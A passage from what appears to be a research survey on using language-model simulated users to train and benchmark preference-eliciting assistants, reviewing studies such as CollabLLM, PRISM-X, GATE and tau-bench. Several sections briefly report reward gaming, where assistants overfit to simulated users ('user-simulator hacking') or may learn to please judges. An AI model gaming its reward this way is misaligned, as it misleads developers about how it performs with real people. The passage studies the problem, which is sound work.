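Better questions explain only part of the 72%. In another test, the original model wrote both answers, one based on the trained questioner's conversation and one based on its own. The answers based on the trained questioner's conversations won at most 57% of the time, and 50% after a third round. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that the original model hadn't learned to use the information the questions brought out. Much of the improvement may have come from making better use of users' replies rather than from asking better questions. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), which reuses the task, reports correcting leakage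 between prompt histories in the original code.

### Systems that people tried

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards a reply for what it leads to later in the conversation. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user for the next few turns, and the reward combines success at the task, a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on writing, coding and mathematics. In tests with simulated users, the trained model on average performed 18.5% better at the tasks and scored 46.3% higher on interactivity than the best result from the untrained model with or without a prompt to ask questions.

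Wu and colleagues then had 201 crowd workers write documents with one of the three assistants. Workers spent 10.4% less time with the trained assistant than with the plain one, and the reported gain in satisfaction was 17.6%. This is good evidence that training with a simulated user can produce a writing assistant that people like. The study didn't cover coding or mathematics, and it used only one kind of simulated user, so we can't tell whether another kind would have worked better.

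Pranav M R and colleagues ran a preregistered study with 76 people, each of whom tried to recreate six photographs by describing them and answering questions. With the trained assistant, participants answered an average of 2.8 questions, compared with 4.9 for the untrained one. They also finished sooner and got descriptions and images closer to the originals, but read and wrote more words per question.

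The benefit was smaller than in simulation, where training had raised the share of hidden details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. The researchers couldn't compute that share for people, but they measured the gain in similarity to the original in both settings. The trained assistant's advantage was 0.040 to 0.195 with simulated users and 0.014 to 0.034 with people. Overfitting could explain the difference, but so could the fact that people wrote their own requests and could stop whenever they liked. Participants also had a fixed target, because the photograph was in front of them throughout, so the study didn't test whether the assistant could help people who were still deciding what they wanted.

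In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for coding and research tasks, using GPT-5-Nano to simulate the user. They scripted 20 preferences about the interaction, such as wanting no questions, and used eight only for testing. The assistant's average score across task success, question quality and respect for preferences rose from 45.3 to 62.0. They report that satisfaction on coding tasks also improved in a study with real users.

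A simulated user's limits can shape what a model learns to ask. In this training setup, each simulated user has a precise version of the task, and the assistant loses reward for any question that this text doesn't answer. The penalty discourages pointless questions, but it also teaches the assistant not to ask about things that a real user knows but nobody wrote down.

For *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight training environments, one of them based on *UserBench*. Models trained with Qwen3-32B as the simulated user also did well with GPT-4o in that role. The researchers also ran a test with real users and report that results could be even better, because people volunteered guidance. Pranav M R and colleagues describe that test as preliminary, with five participants and a procedure vulnerable to data leakage, so it is weak evidence. A training environment based on *UserBench*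 would be better without the benchmark's stall rule, which would encourage stalling.

### Changing only the simulated user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small model with the same algorithm and judges, and varied only the simulated user. In three versions, the simulated user was a language model with a role-playing prompt. In the fourth, it was the same language model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

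| User in training | Score with the simple role-player | Score with an unseen log-trained user | WildBench items satisfied | Preferred by people over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.5 | 61.1 | 51.1% | – |
| Simple role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 87.6 | 74.7 | 56.6% | Not tested |
| Role-player with personas | 87.6 | 76.8 | 57.7% | Not tested |
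| Log-trained user | 88.7 | 82.8 | 61.5% | 58.1% |

The first two score columns are judges' marks out of 100. WildBench is a set of tasks from real conversations, and each task has a checklist. The results in the last column come from 283 people who worked on a piece of writing with two assistants at once and chose the better reply at every turn.

The assistant trained on the simple role-player gained 20 points with that same role-player, 12 with an unseen user, and nothing measurable with people. Overfitting to a simulated user would produce such a drop from 20 to 12, but it can't explain why people saw no measurable benefit from an assistant that still gained 12 points with an unseen user. Both gains were measured by the kind of judging that provided the training reward, so the assistant may also have learned to please the judges. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*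 (2026) provides further evidence that the judge matters. Its small assistants did better on WildBench when the reward came from the simulated user's own assessment of each reply than when it came from a separate judge.

Using a larger model to role-play the user did not significantly improve results on WildBench, but using a larger user model trained on logs did. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person.

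Suh and colleagues followed *CollabLLM*'s study procedure but found no benefit from a role-player, which seems to contradict the earlier result. However, the two projects trained different models and used different rewards. Wu and colleagues rewarded task success and penalised length, while Suh and colleagues relied on judges' ratings of quality. Whether a role-player is good enough apparently depends on the reward. Both studies also measured how much people liked the help they got with writing, which is only indirect evidence of how well an assistant learns someone's preferences.

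### A harder user for existing assistants

A simulated user trained on chat logs can also test an assistant that was never trained with simulated users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b on 343,951 WildChat conversations. It learned to predict the user's next message from a summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would end the conversation. The researchers then had GPT-4o help with 65 coding and mathematics tasks, ten times each. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

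The assistant and the tasks were the same, so the simulated user caused the drop. Part of the drop may have come from UserLM-8b making the tasks harder, rather than from its more natural wording. It passed on less of the necessary information, about 76% compared with 85%, and far more often added demands of its own, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users may do both. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as the more realistic estimate, but they did not have people attempt these tasks. The result shows that GPT-4o's score depends heavily on the simulated user, but not which score is closer to its success with people.

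*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains a simulated user to be realistic by rewarding it when a second model mistakes its conversations for real ones. When the second model was trained only once, the simulated user learned to exploit its weaknesses and became easier to tell from real people. Retraining the second model as the simulated user trained prevented this. A simulated user used to train a question-asking model may also need updating during training, because a user that is realistic with the original assistant may react oddly to the new kinds of question the model learns to ask.

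### Do varied personas prevent overfitting?

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a clear case of overfitting, which it calls "user-simulator hacking". An assistant's training reward rose while its performance on a separate benchmark fell, because it had adapted to the habits of the language model that played its user. High rewards are even less informative if those habits also make the user easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that simulated users created an "easy mode" compared with 451 real users.

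The usual response comes from robotics. Engineers who train a robot in simulation don't know the exact friction of a real floor, so they vary the friction and other properties, such as the robot's mass, from run to run. A robot that copes with all the variations is likely to cope with the real floor too. Varied personas could similarly prepare a questioner for real users, and *LOGIGEN* found that more diverse simulated users reduced the problem.

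The method works only for properties that the designer varies. A developer could train on simulated travellers who value an hour at 5 to 80 euros, and a real traveller who values it at 26 euros would fall well within that range. But if one language model plays them all, every simulated traveller may read each offer carefully, answer truthfully in full sentences and never lose interest. The personas then differ in their true reward but hardly at all in their response model, which is where simulated users and people are likely to differ most.

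Experiments so far give this reply limited support. In Suh and colleagues' comparison, the assistant trained with personas did better than the one trained with the simple role-player, both on WildBench and with the unseen user. But its win rate against the assistant trained with real opening messages was only 51%, within the margin of error, and it lost to the assistant trained with the log-trained user.

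Pranav M R and colleagues varied the response model by training a second assistant on impatient users, who stopped answering after a random number of questions. When tested on impatient users, this assistant recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, while the one trained only on patient users recovered 69.1%. The simulated impatience may have been the wrong kind to train on, because it didn't depend on what the assistant asked. Real participants answered fewer questions from the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already told it enough.

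### A test that would separate the two views

Researchers could train three questioners with the same reward and the same number of conversations. The first would train on a single persona, and the second on many personas played by one language model. The third would train on many personas played by different models, which would sometimes make mistakes, answer vaguely or leave early. Researchers would then test all three questioners on people and on a kind of simulated user not seen in training. For the traveller, the score should be how well each questioner predicts her later choices, so that it doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

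If varying personas works like varying floors, the second questioner should keep most of its advantage in both tests. If only the third questioner keeps its advantage, training needed to vary how the simulated users answer. An advantage that holds with the unseen simulated user but disappears with people would suggest a flaw that all the simulated users share.

The unseen simulated user should behave differently from the one used in training. Andukuri and colleagues swapped Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, which come from the same company. Qian and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, but both were trained to be helpful assistants, so they may be cooperative in the same unrealistic way. A simulated user trained on logs, or a scripted one with its own pattern of errors, would be a stricter test.

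Suh and colleagues' study comes closest to this design, but its participants never tried the persona-trained assistant. Adding that assistant would be the most direct next step, but would require more participants. With at least 90 participants per pair of assistants, the win rates had a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If people preferred the persona-trained assistant 54% of the time, about halfway between the two results in the table, a study of that size couldn't reliably distinguish that result from either. Halving the margin would take about four times as many participants.

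## What it means for a benchmark result to hold for real people

A benchmark result transfers if it also holds for real people. Simulated users can match people at five levels:

| Level of transfer | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Individual answers | A simulated traveller chooses as the particular person she stands for would choose |
| Spread of answers | The same share of simulated and real travellers gives each answer |
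| Absolute scores | A method predicts the same share of new choices in both groups |
| Order of methods | The same method comes first, second and so on |
| Effort and discomfort | Questions that tire or annoy people count against a method to the same degree |

If simulated users reproduced every real person's answers perfectly, the spread of answers, the methods' scores and the ranking of methods would also match those from real people, for any method that learns only from answers. No simulated user comes close to this, and when the answers are reproduced imperfectly, a benchmark can match real people at any one of these levels but not at others.

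Suppose that on every question, half of all travellers choose the fast trip. A simulated user that chooses by coin toss reproduces this split, but it agrees with any particular traveller only half the time. It is also useless for comparing elicitation methods, because no method can predict more than half of its future choices on average.

Suppose a researcher knows the w of 100 real travellers and gives each simulated traveller the w of someone else in the group, along with realistic errors. Apart from chance differences, the spread, the scores and the ranking of methods are the same as with the real group. But the simulated Anna may answer like the real Ben, so the simulation can be used to choose between two methods but not to choose a flight for Anna.

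A simulation can also agree closely with individuals and still rank elicitation methods in the wrong order. Suppose 95% of the questions in a validation test are choices between two trips, and a persona answers all of them as its real counterpart does. The other questions ask what an hour is worth, and the persona reveals its exact w. A method that relies on those answers would beat other methods in the benchmark but lose to them with real people. Mismatches can change the distribution of answers too. If 50 of 100 people say yes and the simulation changes ten of those answers to no, it still agrees with 90% of individuals, but the share of yes answers falls to 40%.

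Simulated users can also produce accurate scores but the wrong order of methods, or the right order but inaccurate scores. If two methods score 70 and 68 with people and 69 and 71 with simulated users, both scores are within three points but the order is wrong. If they score 60 and 55 with people and 95 and 80 in simulation, the order is right but both scores are far too high. Finally, a program could match only people's effort if it answered at random but waited as long as a person would before each answer and quit when a person would.

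### How much an order of a few methods proves

Tests of simulated users often compare only a handful of methods, and a simulator that ranked them at random would sometimes reproduce the human order:

| Methods | Possible orders | Chance of the exact order | Chance of at most one swap of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 2 | Certain |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 6 |
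| 5 | 120 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 24 |

A match across three methods is therefore very weak evidence, and "almost the right order" means little even with four.

When a benchmark ranks several methods, researchers usually compare two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones. *AutoSim* compares its simulated users' ranking of twelve search systems with the official ranking from NIST, the US standards institute. The tau is 0.66, so the rankings agree on about 83% of the 66 pairs. This agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only twelve systems the 95% confidence interval is wide. It runs from 0.30 to 0.90, which means the simulator could be getting anywhere from about one pair in twenty to one in three wrong.

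A simulator can rank systems well without behaving much like a person. *SimEval-IR* (2026) tests three simulators that account for document relevance, each on four datasets with ten retrieval systems. Tau was at least 0.77 in all twelve cases. Measures of how realistically the simulators behaved were only moderately related to agreement on the ranking. Across two of the datasets, the best predictor was how closely simulators matched people in how far down the results they clicked, with an absolute correlation of 0.43. A classifier-based measure of realism had a correlation of 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. But within one dataset, some correlations reached 0.75, so realism may matter more in some settings.

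In both projects, the reference ranking came from stored judgements of which documents are relevant, not from people using the systems. In *Validating Search Query Simulations*, Kruff, Bernard and Schaer (2026) still call it an open question whether simulated users are valid for evaluating search systems. Elicitation methods have had fewer such tests. Most of the direct evidence on personas comes from two experiments.

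### GATE: the same methods with people and personas

Li and colleagues tested an approach they call generative active task elicitation, or GATE, in which a language model makes up its questions as it goes. In the three versions they tried, GPT-4 invented examples for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions. The main alternative was to have people describe what they wanted in a short paragraph. For article recommendations, they also tested two methods in which people labeled existing news articles, chosen either at random or from a different group of similar articles each time.

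The study had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 for each method in each domain. Each person used one method for up to five minutes, then judged a fixed set of new cases. According to the version Li and colleagues published in 2025, these sets contained 16 articles, 28 situations in which someone might steal bread, and 54 email addresses.

The score is the gain in the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual judgements. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.5 before any questions and 0.8 afterwards, the gain is 0.3 for someone who says yes and −0.3 for someone who says no. Li and colleagues plotted this gain minute by minute and took the area under the curve, so a method that learned quickly scored higher than one that reached the same level later.

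With people, all three versions of GATE did better than asking nothing in every domain, although for email addresses only the improvement from invented examples was significant. For articles, open-ended questions did significantly better than the alternatives. In the moral domain, no version was significantly better than having participants write a paragraph. Participants generally found GATE no more mentally demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less demanding.

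Li and colleagues then ran the methods on personas for up to five turns. Because a persona doesn't need time to read or think, they measured results by turn instead of by minute, and recalculated the human results the same way. The methods that did better with personas generally also did better with people for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements. Li and colleagues suggest that a single persona prompt may not capture the subtleties of moral reasoning, and conclude that personas can be a useful guide in some cases but cannot yet replace participants.

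Both the successes and the failure are weak evidence. For email addresses and moral judgements, people tried only four methods, and one of these was a single written paragraph with no series of turns to compare. A random ordering of the other three would be right one time in six. In the moral domain, there was also no significant difference between GATE and the paragraph when people used them. If several methods work about equally well with people, no simulator can reproduce their order reliably, because another 30 participants per method might reverse it. The failure in the moral domain may mean that the personas misrepresented moral reasoning, or that the methods hardly differed.

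The experiment also provides little evidence about the other levels. The personas were invented rather than copied from the participants, so nobody could compare each participant's answers with those of a matching persona. The only measure of effort was the number of turns. If an open-ended question takes 40 seconds to answer and a yes-or-no question takes 10, five minutes allow seven open-ended questions or thirty yes-or-no questions. A method could therefore outperform another over the same number of turns but do worse in the same amount of time, and the persona runs can only predict the per-turn result.

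Even the ranking of methods found with people depended on the model that made the predictions. Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. When they gave the same human transcripts to GPT-4o, open-ended questions were still clearly ahead for articles but fell behind for email addresses. Careless answers misled GPT-4o more easily. One participant said that an address doesn't need a full stop after the @ sign, and later accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4o inferred from the first answer that the participant would reject this address, while GPT-4 did not. The persona runs therefore predicted which methods worked well with people and that version of GPT-4 together, so a developer who uses a newer model needs to check again.

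### *PRISM-X*: people and their simulated twins

*PRISM-X* allows a comparison person by person, because its simulated users are modelled on its participants. It tests personalisation, in which an assistant adapts to someone using information she gave earlier, instead of live questioning. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, had all rated chatbot replies two years before. They now compared four assistants:

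- **Base** is Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, without any adaptation.
- **Pooled** is the same model after further training on the earlier ratings of all participants together.
- **Personal** adds to that training a set of learned numbers for each participant, which the model reads before her message.
- **Prompted** is a Llama model whose instructions contain a description of the participant. Some participants got an 8B model and others a 70B one, and the description was either basic demographics or a fuller summary.

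Each participant held four rounds of conversation, one each about a topic of her choice, her values, a controversial issue and her emotional wellbeing. In each round she sent the same opening message to all four assistants, without knowing which was which, and kept talking to them side by side for at least two minutes. She then ranked the assistants and rated each from 0 to 100.

People preferred the two trained assistants. Compared with Base, Personal scored 5.8 points higher, Pooled 4.3 points higher and Prompted 3.6 points lower. Personal's 1.5-point lead over Pooled was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the rankings, so learning about the individual added little beyond learning from the whole group.

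The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant using her profile. In the Sim-Judgement condition, the simulated twin read the four conversations the real person had held and ranked the assistants. In the Sim-Dynamic condition, the twin held its own conversations on the same kind of topic, with the same number of turns, and then ranked the assistants. Sim-Dynamic is closer to how benchmarks use simulated users, since a benchmark has no human conversations to show the simulated users.

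The table compares 1,855 rounds from 497 people. The third column converts each condition's average tau into the share of pairs of assistants that the twin ordered the same way as the person.

| Source of the ranking | Overall order of the four assistants | Pairs in the person's order | Same favourite as the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Judgement | Top two swapped | 61% | 40.1% |
| Sim-Dynamic | Same as people's | 56% | 32.3% |
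| The person's own ratings | – | 79% | 68.8% |
| Random ranking | Right 1 time in 24 | 50% | 25% |

Within a single experiment, Sim-Judgement was better at predicting individuals, while Sim-Dynamic was better at reproducing the overall order of the assistants. Sim-Judgement swapped two assistants in that order, but people barely distinguished between them.

The researchers used the row for the person's own ratings as the ceiling. It shows how closely the ranking implied by a person's ratings matched the ranking she gave in the same round. Both came from the same sitting, so a retest weeks later might give a lower ceiling. But Sim-Dynamic was so close to random that even a somewhat lower ceiling would still be far above it.

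### How the average can be right when the individuals are wrong

Suppose 60% of people prefer assistant A to assistant B, and each person's simulated twin also picks A with a probability of 60%, regardless of whom it represents. The totals match, but twins agree with the people they represent only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Averaging over hundreds of people cancels out the errors about individuals, as long as those errors don't favour one assistant.

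Sim-Dynamic's predictions may reflect little more than which assistants are popular. The odds ratios in *PRISM-X* imply that people ranked Personal first in about a third of rounds. Always predicting Personal would therefore have been right about a third of the time, no worse than Sim-Dynamic's 32.3%. Sim-Judgement did better, at 40.1%, but its twins were given the person's own conversations.

The evidence for the overall order is stronger than the order alone suggests. The researchers also estimated how strongly each group favoured each assistant, and the estimates for people had a correlation of 0.99 with those for Sim-Judgement and 0.98 with those for Sim-Dynamic. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values would reach 0.98 only 1% of the time. But a third condition, in which the twin started from the person's real opening message, put Prompted above Base, whereas people had ranked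 Prompted first significantly less often than Base. This small change to the simulation reversed a real difference in people's preferences, even though the correlation was still 0.95.

Another, simpler explanation for much of the agreement is that people and simulated users favoured longer conversations to a similar degree. The average first reply was 355 characters for the two trained assistants, 306 for Base and 262 for Prompted. A respondent that always chose the longest reply would therefore have ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, except for a tie at the top. The twins' success could reflect a good understanding of what people want, but it could also reflect a shared preference for length, which would not help to compare methods whose replies are equally long.

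Sim-Dynamic's twins also favored the assistant listed first in their prompt, ranking it best in 44.9% of rounds and the last one best in only 7.2%. People ranked the assistant in each of the four screen positions best in 23% to 29% of rounds. The twins' sixfold difference by position was much larger than the difference in quality between the assistants, since people ranked Personal first only about twice as often as Prompted. The researchers kept this bias from ruining the comparison by shuffling the assistants in every round, so it mostly cancelled out in the totals, though it still distorted individual rankings. A new method would probably win in a benchmark that always listed it first.

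### Spread, scores and effort in the same experiment

The simulated users in *PRISM-X* differed much less from one another than the participants did. They tended to bring up general policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent news came up almost only in human conversations. The gap in variation was largest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where participants varied most and the simulated users remained similar to one another.

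Some absolute scores also failed to transfer from simulated users to people. A language model graded the assistants' behavior from 1 to 10. The same assistants scored higher with simulated users than with people on flattery and excessive agreement (by 0.41), specific advice (by 0.85) and stating opinions (by 1.25). A developer who measured flattery only in simulated conversations would have overestimated it, because the way the simulated users talked changed the assistants' replies. Similarly, overly cooperative simulated users can raise an agent's success rate in service benchmarks.

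The experiment could not test effort because the researchers copied the number of turns from each human conversation. They also asked participants how acceptable they found different ways of learning their preferences. Methods that rely on explicit answers, such as ratings or stated preferences, averaged 74.2 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits averaged 52.5. People may therefore prefer answering a few questions to having a system draw its own conclusions about them, which is an argument for elicitation that counting turns would not reveal.

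All of these figures come from GPT-4o given a written profile. The researchers call this a widely used but relatively naive approach and say that more advanced simulators may do better. They did not repeat the experiment with another model as the twin, so it's unclear which failures are specific to GPT-4o.

### What "method A beats method B" requires

To claim that one elicitation method beats another for real people, a researcher needs the two methods to rank in the same order with real users as with simulated ones, when both require the same effort from the user. The simulated users don't have to match particular people, and both scores can be too high. The claim "A is accurate enough to release" also depends on the absolute scores, and "A is ten points better" depends on the difference between them. "A has learned what this traveller wants" depends on individual answers, so persona twins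 like those in *PRISM-X* are a poor basis for it.

The spread of preferences among the personas still matters indirectly, because it can change how the methods rank. Suppose method A correctly predicts 10 percentage points more choices than B for travellers in a hurry and 5 points fewer for everyone else. If 20% of real travellers are in a hurry but 60% of the personas are, A will be 4 points ahead in the benchmark and 2 points behind with real travellers. Similarly, in Toubia, Hauser and Garcia's simulations, adaptive questions beat tailored ones only when the buyers' preferences varied. A benchmark whose personas all resemble each other could therefore rank the wrong method first, even if every persona were plausible.

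Effort can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Simulated travellers always finish, so a method that needs eight difficult comparisons may beat one that needs eight easy ones. If many real travellers give up after the fifth difficult comparison, the easier method could win. This matters less when both methods use the same kind of question and differ only in how they interpret the answers.

Ordering one pair of methods correctly can't establish that a simulator's rankings hold for people, because a random guess would be right half the time. A simulator's record on many earlier pairs is better evidence, but only if those pairs were about as close in performance as A and B. Suppose a simulator orders 83% of pairs correctly, as in *AutoSim*, and half of the pairs are so far apart that it always gets them right. It is then right on only 66% of the other half, the close pairs. These usually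 matter most, because new methods often improve on old ones by small margins. A method can also be well ahead in simulation and still lose with people, as Kim and colleagues' reversal between scripted and human labels shows. To compare a close pair, researchers need people to answer the questions from both methods, even if they use a statistical correction to keep the number of participants small.

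## How language-model respondents differ from the people they imitate

Researchers have found that, compared with people, personas tend to cooperate more, repeat their answers more reliably, calculate more, resemble one another more and give more generous ratings. These differences could favour one elicitation method over another.

The most detailed comparisons use τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task gives a simulated customer a written goal, such as returning an item or changing a flight. The agent, which is also a language model, talks to the customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow the company's rules. A program then checks whether the database is in the correct state.

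These tasks don't test how well an agent learns someone's preferences, because the customer's instructions already state what she wants. Applying their results to elicitation therefore assumes that a language model that is too helpful as a customer would also be too helpful when answering an elicitation method's questions about trips.

### Customers who make it easy

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares how well GPT-5.2 performs as an agent on 165 tasks when a person or one of 31 language models plays the customer. The human data come from 451 people, with three conversations per task. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. It did worse with the four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, but the researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following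 complex instructions. One of them, UserLM-8b, sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

The general-purpose models may have been easier to serve because of how they wrote. In the transcripts, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers often gave a name, email address, order number and date all at once, where a person might mention only a return and a first name. People also complained more when something went wrong, while simulated customers tended to try another approach politely. These counts are approximate because they rely on word lists and text patterns. The study didn't test which habit raised the agent's success rate.

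In an elicitation benchmark, such cooperation would help methods that ask poor questions. Suppose one method asks the traveller only to describe her trip, while another follows up with questions about price, time and connections. A real traveller may say only that she needs to get to Lisbon, and the follow-up questions then bring out the rest. A persona that immediately states her budget, deadline and dislike of layovers makes those questions redundant. If the benchmark also penalises extra questions, the worse method scores higher. Simulated users also tend to accept most recommendations, which would have a similar effect because a method could succeed after eliciting few of the traveller's preferences.

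The researchers used their findings to rewrite GPT-5-mini's prompt so that it would behave more like a person, then tested the new prompt on 50 tasks. Some of the model's behaviors moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

### Errors in both directions

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Changing the customer raised the score by about nine points, which a developer would probably report as clear progress if it came from a new agent.

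They then ran 18 of the tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To cover a range of difficulty, they had first run every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes from zero to five. This set the average success rate in simulation at 50%. With participants from the United States, it was 45.2%.

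The difference is small because simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy, and these larger errors partly cancel out. On the tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On the tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, or 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

The first error is probably overstated, because five failures don't mean the agent always fails. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, a task with no successes in five runs would have an expected success rate of 1/7, or 14%, in new runs. This would account for almost half of the gap. The same calculation gives 4/7, or 57%, for tasks with three successes, so it explains little of the second error. But each difficulty level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could shift the level's result by many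 points.

Errors of this kind could change how a benchmark ranks elicitation methods that work well with different users. If a simulated user makes the hardest cases look impossible, a method that could handle them with real people gets no credit. If it makes moderate cases too easy, the benchmark can't detect another method's failures on them.

### Consistent answers

Language models can also answer a repeated question more consistently than people do, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it simulated participants in the General Social Survey retest. This consistency favours methods that can't recover from a mistake, such as the halving procedure.

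Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, measured a related kind of consistency in reviews of scientific papers. Reviewers had marked each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation and contribution, and given it an overall rating from 1 to 10. Kitch and Shah looked for the rule that best predicted the overall rating from the three marks, requiring only that a higher mark never lowered the rating. They call the rule's average squared error the "irreducible error" because no rule of this kind could do better on those reviews.

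The irreducible error was 0.321 for GPT-4o, 1.139 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.251 for people, with about 27,800 reviews from each source. GPT-4o's ratings typically differed by 0.6 points (the square root of the error) from the rule that best predicted them, compared with 1.1 points for people's ratings.

But the human figure of 1.251 combines many reviewers, while each model is a single reviewer. Suppose that for the same three marks, one person always gives a rating of 5 and another always gives 7. The best single rule predicts 6 and is wrong by one point every time, so the irreducible error is 1 even though both reviewers are perfectly consistent. Some of the 1.251 must come from such disagreements, but we can't tell how much from Kitch and Shah's comparison.

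A model can also be about as noisy as people and still have different preferences. Llama's irreducible error was close to people's, but its rule for turning marks into ratings was very different. The average squared difference from the human rule was 5.157 for Llama and 0.971 for GPT-4o, or typical differences of about 2.3 points and 1 point. A designer who added noise to a persona until it looked as inconsistent as people might still have a persona with preferences different from theirs.

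### Predicting rational people

A persona's answers may also follow a simple formula more closely than a person's would. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as 5 dollars for certain or an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing. They compared the predictions for 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people, with people's choices and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value (the sum of each payout multiplied by its probability).

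Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict people's choices between gambles. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule of picking the gamble with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, but only 0.61 with people's choices. Adding demographic profiles to the prompt didn't change the overall result. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

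Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions of people followed the rule much less closely, but they were also less accurate. When GPT-4-Turbo answered immediately, it sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. Turning off a persona's reasoning can therefore make it less rational without making it more human.

People probably depart from the rule in systematic ways, not just through random slips. If everyone picked the better gamble 70% of the time, every problem would show roughly a 70–30 split in its favour, and the correlation with the rule would be close to 1. Psychologists have found more systematic patterns, such as a willingness to take risks for unlikely gains, and adding random errors to a persona's answers wouldn't reproduce them.

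When a trip involves risk, a language-model persona that calculates expected values may answer differently from a real traveller. Suppose both value an hour at 26 euros (w = 26), and a connection has a 5% chance of causing a ten-hour delay. The expected delay is half an hour, so the persona would pay up to 13 euros for a direct trip. The real traveller might pay up to 40 euros to avoid the worry. A method that assumes people calculate expected values would estimate w correctly from the persona's answer, but would infer from the real traveller's answer that an hour is worth 80 euros.

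Reading a persona's answers is a poor way to detect this problem, because people also overestimate how rational others are. In another test, Liu and colleagues had language models infer someone's preferences from her choices, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. A researcher may therefore find a persona believable because its answers match her mistaken idea of how people choose.

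Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and it's unclear whether newer models make the same mistake. More recent studies mostly test what models choose themselves rather than what they predict people will choose. A model's own choices may differ from its predictions, although GPT-4o's were similar. When Liu and colleagues told it to make the choices itself, their correlation with the expected-value rule was 0.90.

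Several of these studies suggest that newer or larger models are at least as rational. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that Qwen3-4B, in reasoning mode, chose between gambles and certain payments almost exactly by expected value. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that newer models are more risk-neutral, and suggests that they are better at applying the expected-value rule. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, found that larger models were more rational across tests from psychology, economics and other fields.

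In experiments on economic and financial decisions, by contrast, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger or more advanced models answered tasks about preferences more like people do. On tasks about beliefs, advanced large models often gave rational answers. Since elicitation is mainly about preferences, GPT-4o's mistake may not persist in newer models. Rerunning Liu and colleagues' prediction task on current models would show whether it does.

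### Noise within a respondent and variety between respondents

In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) found that language models' answers can vary more than people's, although the models' consistency might suggest the opposite. The researchers collected 29 studies that organisations had run on UXtweak, an online research platform. Across 78 tasks, 2,073 participants had chosen between designs such as screen layouts, illustrations or pieces of text.

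In the main simulation, GPT-4.1 received a description of the whole group of participants and wrote 20 people's answers at a time. The simulated participants' most popular design matched the real participants' in 53% of tasks. A random guess would match half the time in tasks with two designs and a third of the time in tasks with three. GPT-5.2 matched in 65% of tasks, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which runs such tests with people, although they declare no competing interests.

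Kuric and colleagues used normalised entropy to measure how evenly the answers were spread. It is 0 if everyone picks the same design and 1 if all designs are equally popular. They also ran a version in which each persona answered separately. The last column shows the split between two designs that would give the same entropy.

| Source of answers | Average entropy | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
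| People | 0.86 | 72–28 |
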